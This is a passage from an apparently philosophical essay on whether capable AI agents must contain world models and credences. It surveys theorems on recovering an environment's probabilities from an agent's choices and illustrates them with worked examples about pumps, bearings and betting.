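This is highest when p = 1. So the new training pushes the network's next-word probability from 0.625 towards 1, although the evidence about the coin is the same. This may partly explain why GPT-4 became less well calibrated after its further training. Other rewards can have the opposite effect. The small models that learned to imitate a Bayesian program's flight recommendations became better at using evidence, even in tasks that weren't about flights.

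### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Other theorems concern systems that act. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that if an agent continues to choose well when its environment changes, an observer can work out the causes and probabilities in that environment from the agent's choices.

Suppose a missed fault is twice as bad as a needless stop, so the engineer should stop the pump when the probability of a worn bearing is above 1/3. The tester tells her that, with probability r, someone has swapped in a worn bearing, and that otherwise nothing has changed. If the original probability is 0.20, the new one is r + (1 − r) × 0.20, which reaches 1/3 when r is 1/6. If the tester sees her switch from running the pump to stopping it at r = 1/6, the tester can calculate that the original probability was 0.20.

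Other changes test whether an engineer knows what causes what. If someone sets off the alarm by hand, a competent engineer ignores it, because alarms don't wear out bearings. An engineer who knew only that alarms and worn bearings occur together would stop the pump.

The proof assumes that the tester knows what the agent values, and that the agent's decision doesn't affect the facts on which its payoff depends. It also requires the agent to cope with changes to any variable in the environment, though it is told what has changed. Under these conditions, in almost all environments, a perfect agent's choices are enough to identify the whole network of causes behind its payoff, including variables the agent can't observe. If the agent falls slightly short of the best possible payoff, the error in the recovered probabilities is at most proportional to the shortfall, and the tester may miss weak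 causes.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that acts repeatedly and can pursue many goals. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see the current one. The agent can eventually get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between states never change. An observer wants to recover those probabilities.

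Suppose a robot can press a button to reset a jammed pump, and this restarts the pump 30% of the time. The tester offers the robot a choice between two goals for its next ten attempts: at most k restarts, or more than k. The robot's first move commits it to one of them. With k = 2, it should choose "more than 2", which has a 62% chance. With k = 3, it should choose "at most 3", which has a 65% chance. The tester can infer from this switch that the button works between about 26% and 36% of the time. With 1,000 attempts, a perfect robot's switch would narrow the range to about 0.1 percentage points.

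For imperfect agents, Richens and colleagues prove a limit on the error. Let P be the true probability and n the depth of the goals, which is the number of steps the agent must complete in order. Let δ be the largest fraction by which the agent's chance of success falls short of the best possible. Then:

error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / [(n − 1)(1 − δ)] )

With P = 0.3 and goals of depth 100, the error is at most 0.07 for an agent that always achieves 90% of the best possible success rate, and at most 0.21 for one that achieves only 10%. With goals of depth 10,000, the limit on the weaker agent's error falls to 0.02. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover, because the error can be larger than the probability. If P is 0.001, the better agent's limit at depth 100 is about 0.005, five times P, so the agent may not have learned that the event can happen.

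This result depends on how many steps the goals take. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent only has to reach a goal in its next step, an observer can't determine any of the probabilities from its choices, even if it chooses perfectly. Such an agent needs to know which act is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Much the same is true of an animal that only has to choose between climbing and fleeing.

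The method was tested in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. As the agent trained on more data, it succeeded at longer goals, and the model recovered from it became more accurate. The error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the length of the goals, as the theorem suggests. This held even though the agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions.

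### Agents that see only part of their environment

The 2025 theorem covers agents that can see everything relevant. These agents have no hidden facts to infer, so the theorem has little bearing on how a system updates its beliefs. Two papers from 2026 extend it to agents with incomplete information.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves that an observer can still recover the probabilities when the agent acts partly at random and sees only part of its environment. The proof requires the agent to achieve more than half of the best possible success rate, because an agent could achieve half by tossing a coin to choose between the two goals.

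However, Cifuentes points out that this result doesn't require the agent to learn anything from its observations. After its first choice, an agent can do as well as possible by moving at random, since it has unlimited time and will eventually make all the required attempts. The goals also concern the real states, so an agent may achieve one without knowing that it has. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, the theorem would fail, because an agent that always saw the same thing could perform perfectly without knowing how its environment worked.

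Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, uses bets about future observations, so an agent can do better by using past evidence. Suppose two pumps are silent now, but one set off its alarm several times last week. That pump has a 0.8 probability of failing this week, and the other has a 0.2 probability. An agent can win 80% of the time by betting that the first pump will fail and the second won't. If its memory doesn't distinguish the two histories, it must bet the same way on both pumps, or with the same probabilities if it bets at random, so it will win only 50% of the time on average. An agent that averages more than 50% must therefore remember something about the alarms.

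An agent can make these bets by storing only "likely" or "unlikely" instead of a probability, because it would bet the same way at a probability of 0.6 as at 0.9. Nayebi proves that even perfect betting of this kind doesn't generally reveal the agent's probabilities.

The tester can recover the agent's probabilities by offering it a choice between a bet on the pump and a lottery with a known chance of winning, and varying that chance. The same method can reveal an engineer's credence from her preferences. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and a perfect agent, the typical error in the recovered probabilities is at most about 0.05. If the agent falls short of the best possible success rate by 1% on average, the limit rises to 0.15.

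An agent that chose almost perfectly between such bets and lotteries, whatever it had seen so far, would approximately satisfy the as-if claim for those bets. The number recovered from its choices after each history would have to be close to the probability given that history, as conditionalization requires of an agent whose prior matches the real frequencies. Most practical tasks demand less, since an agent only needs to notice evidence that changes the best act. Training on log loss comes closer to Nayebi's lotteries, because it penalizes a prediction of 0.6 when the right one is 0.9.

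### From a recoverable model to a represented one

Nayebi proves that a successful agent's memory must distinguish certain histories, but does not show how it must store the difference. The other theorems are only about the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown that the agent's policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses it, for example to plan.

The main reason for doubt is that the observer supplies much of what is needed to infer a belief. In the case of the reset button, the tester chooses the goals, assumes that the robot is competent, and uses the mathematics of repeated trials to turn a switch between k = 2 and k = 3 into a probability. *How much information does an optimal policy contain about its environment?* gives a simpler example. A mouse has learned to find cheese, which is in yellow boxes and not in blue ones. Someone who knows that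 the mouse always finds the cheese can learn where the cheese is by watching which box the mouse chews. But the mouse might only have a habit of chewing yellow things, without any belief about where the cheese is.

That post explains a theorem from *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026). The theorem concerns an agent that pursues a single goal perfectly and an observer who starts out knowing nothing about the environment. If there are n states and m actions, learning the agent's policy gives the observer exactly n log₂ m bits of information. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits, but a full description needs 1,900 separate probabilities. So even perfect success at one goal is evidence of only a small part of a model. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about what form that part takes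 inside the agent.

Success at many goals does not logically require an internal model either. According to Nayebi, the proof by Richens and colleagues needs a number of goals on the order of the goal depth times the number of actions times the square of the number of states. For goals of depth 50 in the same environment, that is about 100,000 goals. A machine could store the right first move for each goal, along with simple directions for getting from state to state. The observer could then recover an accurate model from this machine, even though it is essentially Block's lookup table.

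The case for an internal model is stronger if the agent also succeeds at goals outside that list. The number of possible goals grows so fast with their length that no table could cover them all, but the 1,900 probabilities are enough, in principle, to work out a good policy for any of them. No other known mechanism generalizes so widely from so little stored information. Training data is also limited, which favours a compact solution that works for many goals over a separate answer for each.

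This is an inference to the best explanation, not a proof, and it could fail if a large collection of rough shortcuts did nearly as well. It is stronger the more the variety of the agent's successes exceeds what the agent could have stored. A comment on *Clarifying the agent like structure problem* mentions black holes, which draw distant matter into a small region without any model of the world. But a black hole always has this same effect and can't be given a new goal.

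Studies of networks' internal activity suggest that they do form models of this kind, at least in narrow tasks. Richens and Everitt cite a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board in its activity, and when they altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Among the models trained on flights, however, the one that had learned from correct answers seemed to contain information about users' preferences that it didn't fully use. So a tester can't assume that a system acts on everything it represents.

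### A model of change and a changing credence

Even if an agent contains and uses a world model, that model may not be a credence of the kind that conditionalization governs. Researchers use the term "world model" loosely, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists among its meanings models of how an environment changes, video generators and learned simulators. Richens and colleagues use it to mean the probabilities of moving from one state to another. In their setting, these probabilities never change, and the agent has already learned them when the test begins. If the reset button started to work 60% of the time, an agent that kept its stored probability of 0.3 would do badly, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

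An agent that tracks something hidden needs both a model of how it changes and a credence about its current state. Suppose a good bearing has a 5% chance of wearing out each week, and worn bearings stay worn. An engineer whose credence that a bearing is worn is 0.20 should raise it to 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.24 a week later, even without new evidence. If the alarm then goes off, she multiplies her odds by the likelihood ratio of 3, which gives a credence of about 0.49. Her credence changes twice while the 5% in her model stays the same.

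Engineers build some AI agents this way. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes agents that maintain a probability distribution over the hidden state of their environment and revise it with each observation. The designers built the credence into those systems. The coin network might develop something similar through training, with the two coins' biases stored in its weights and the probability of each coin represented in its changing activity.

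Nayebi's theorem comes closest to showing that success requires such a changing state, but its definition of memory covers anything about the past that the agent's choices depend on, including a complete record of the evidence. A language model that rereads the whole conversation before each answer can therefore meet the requirement without carrying a credence from one answer to the next.
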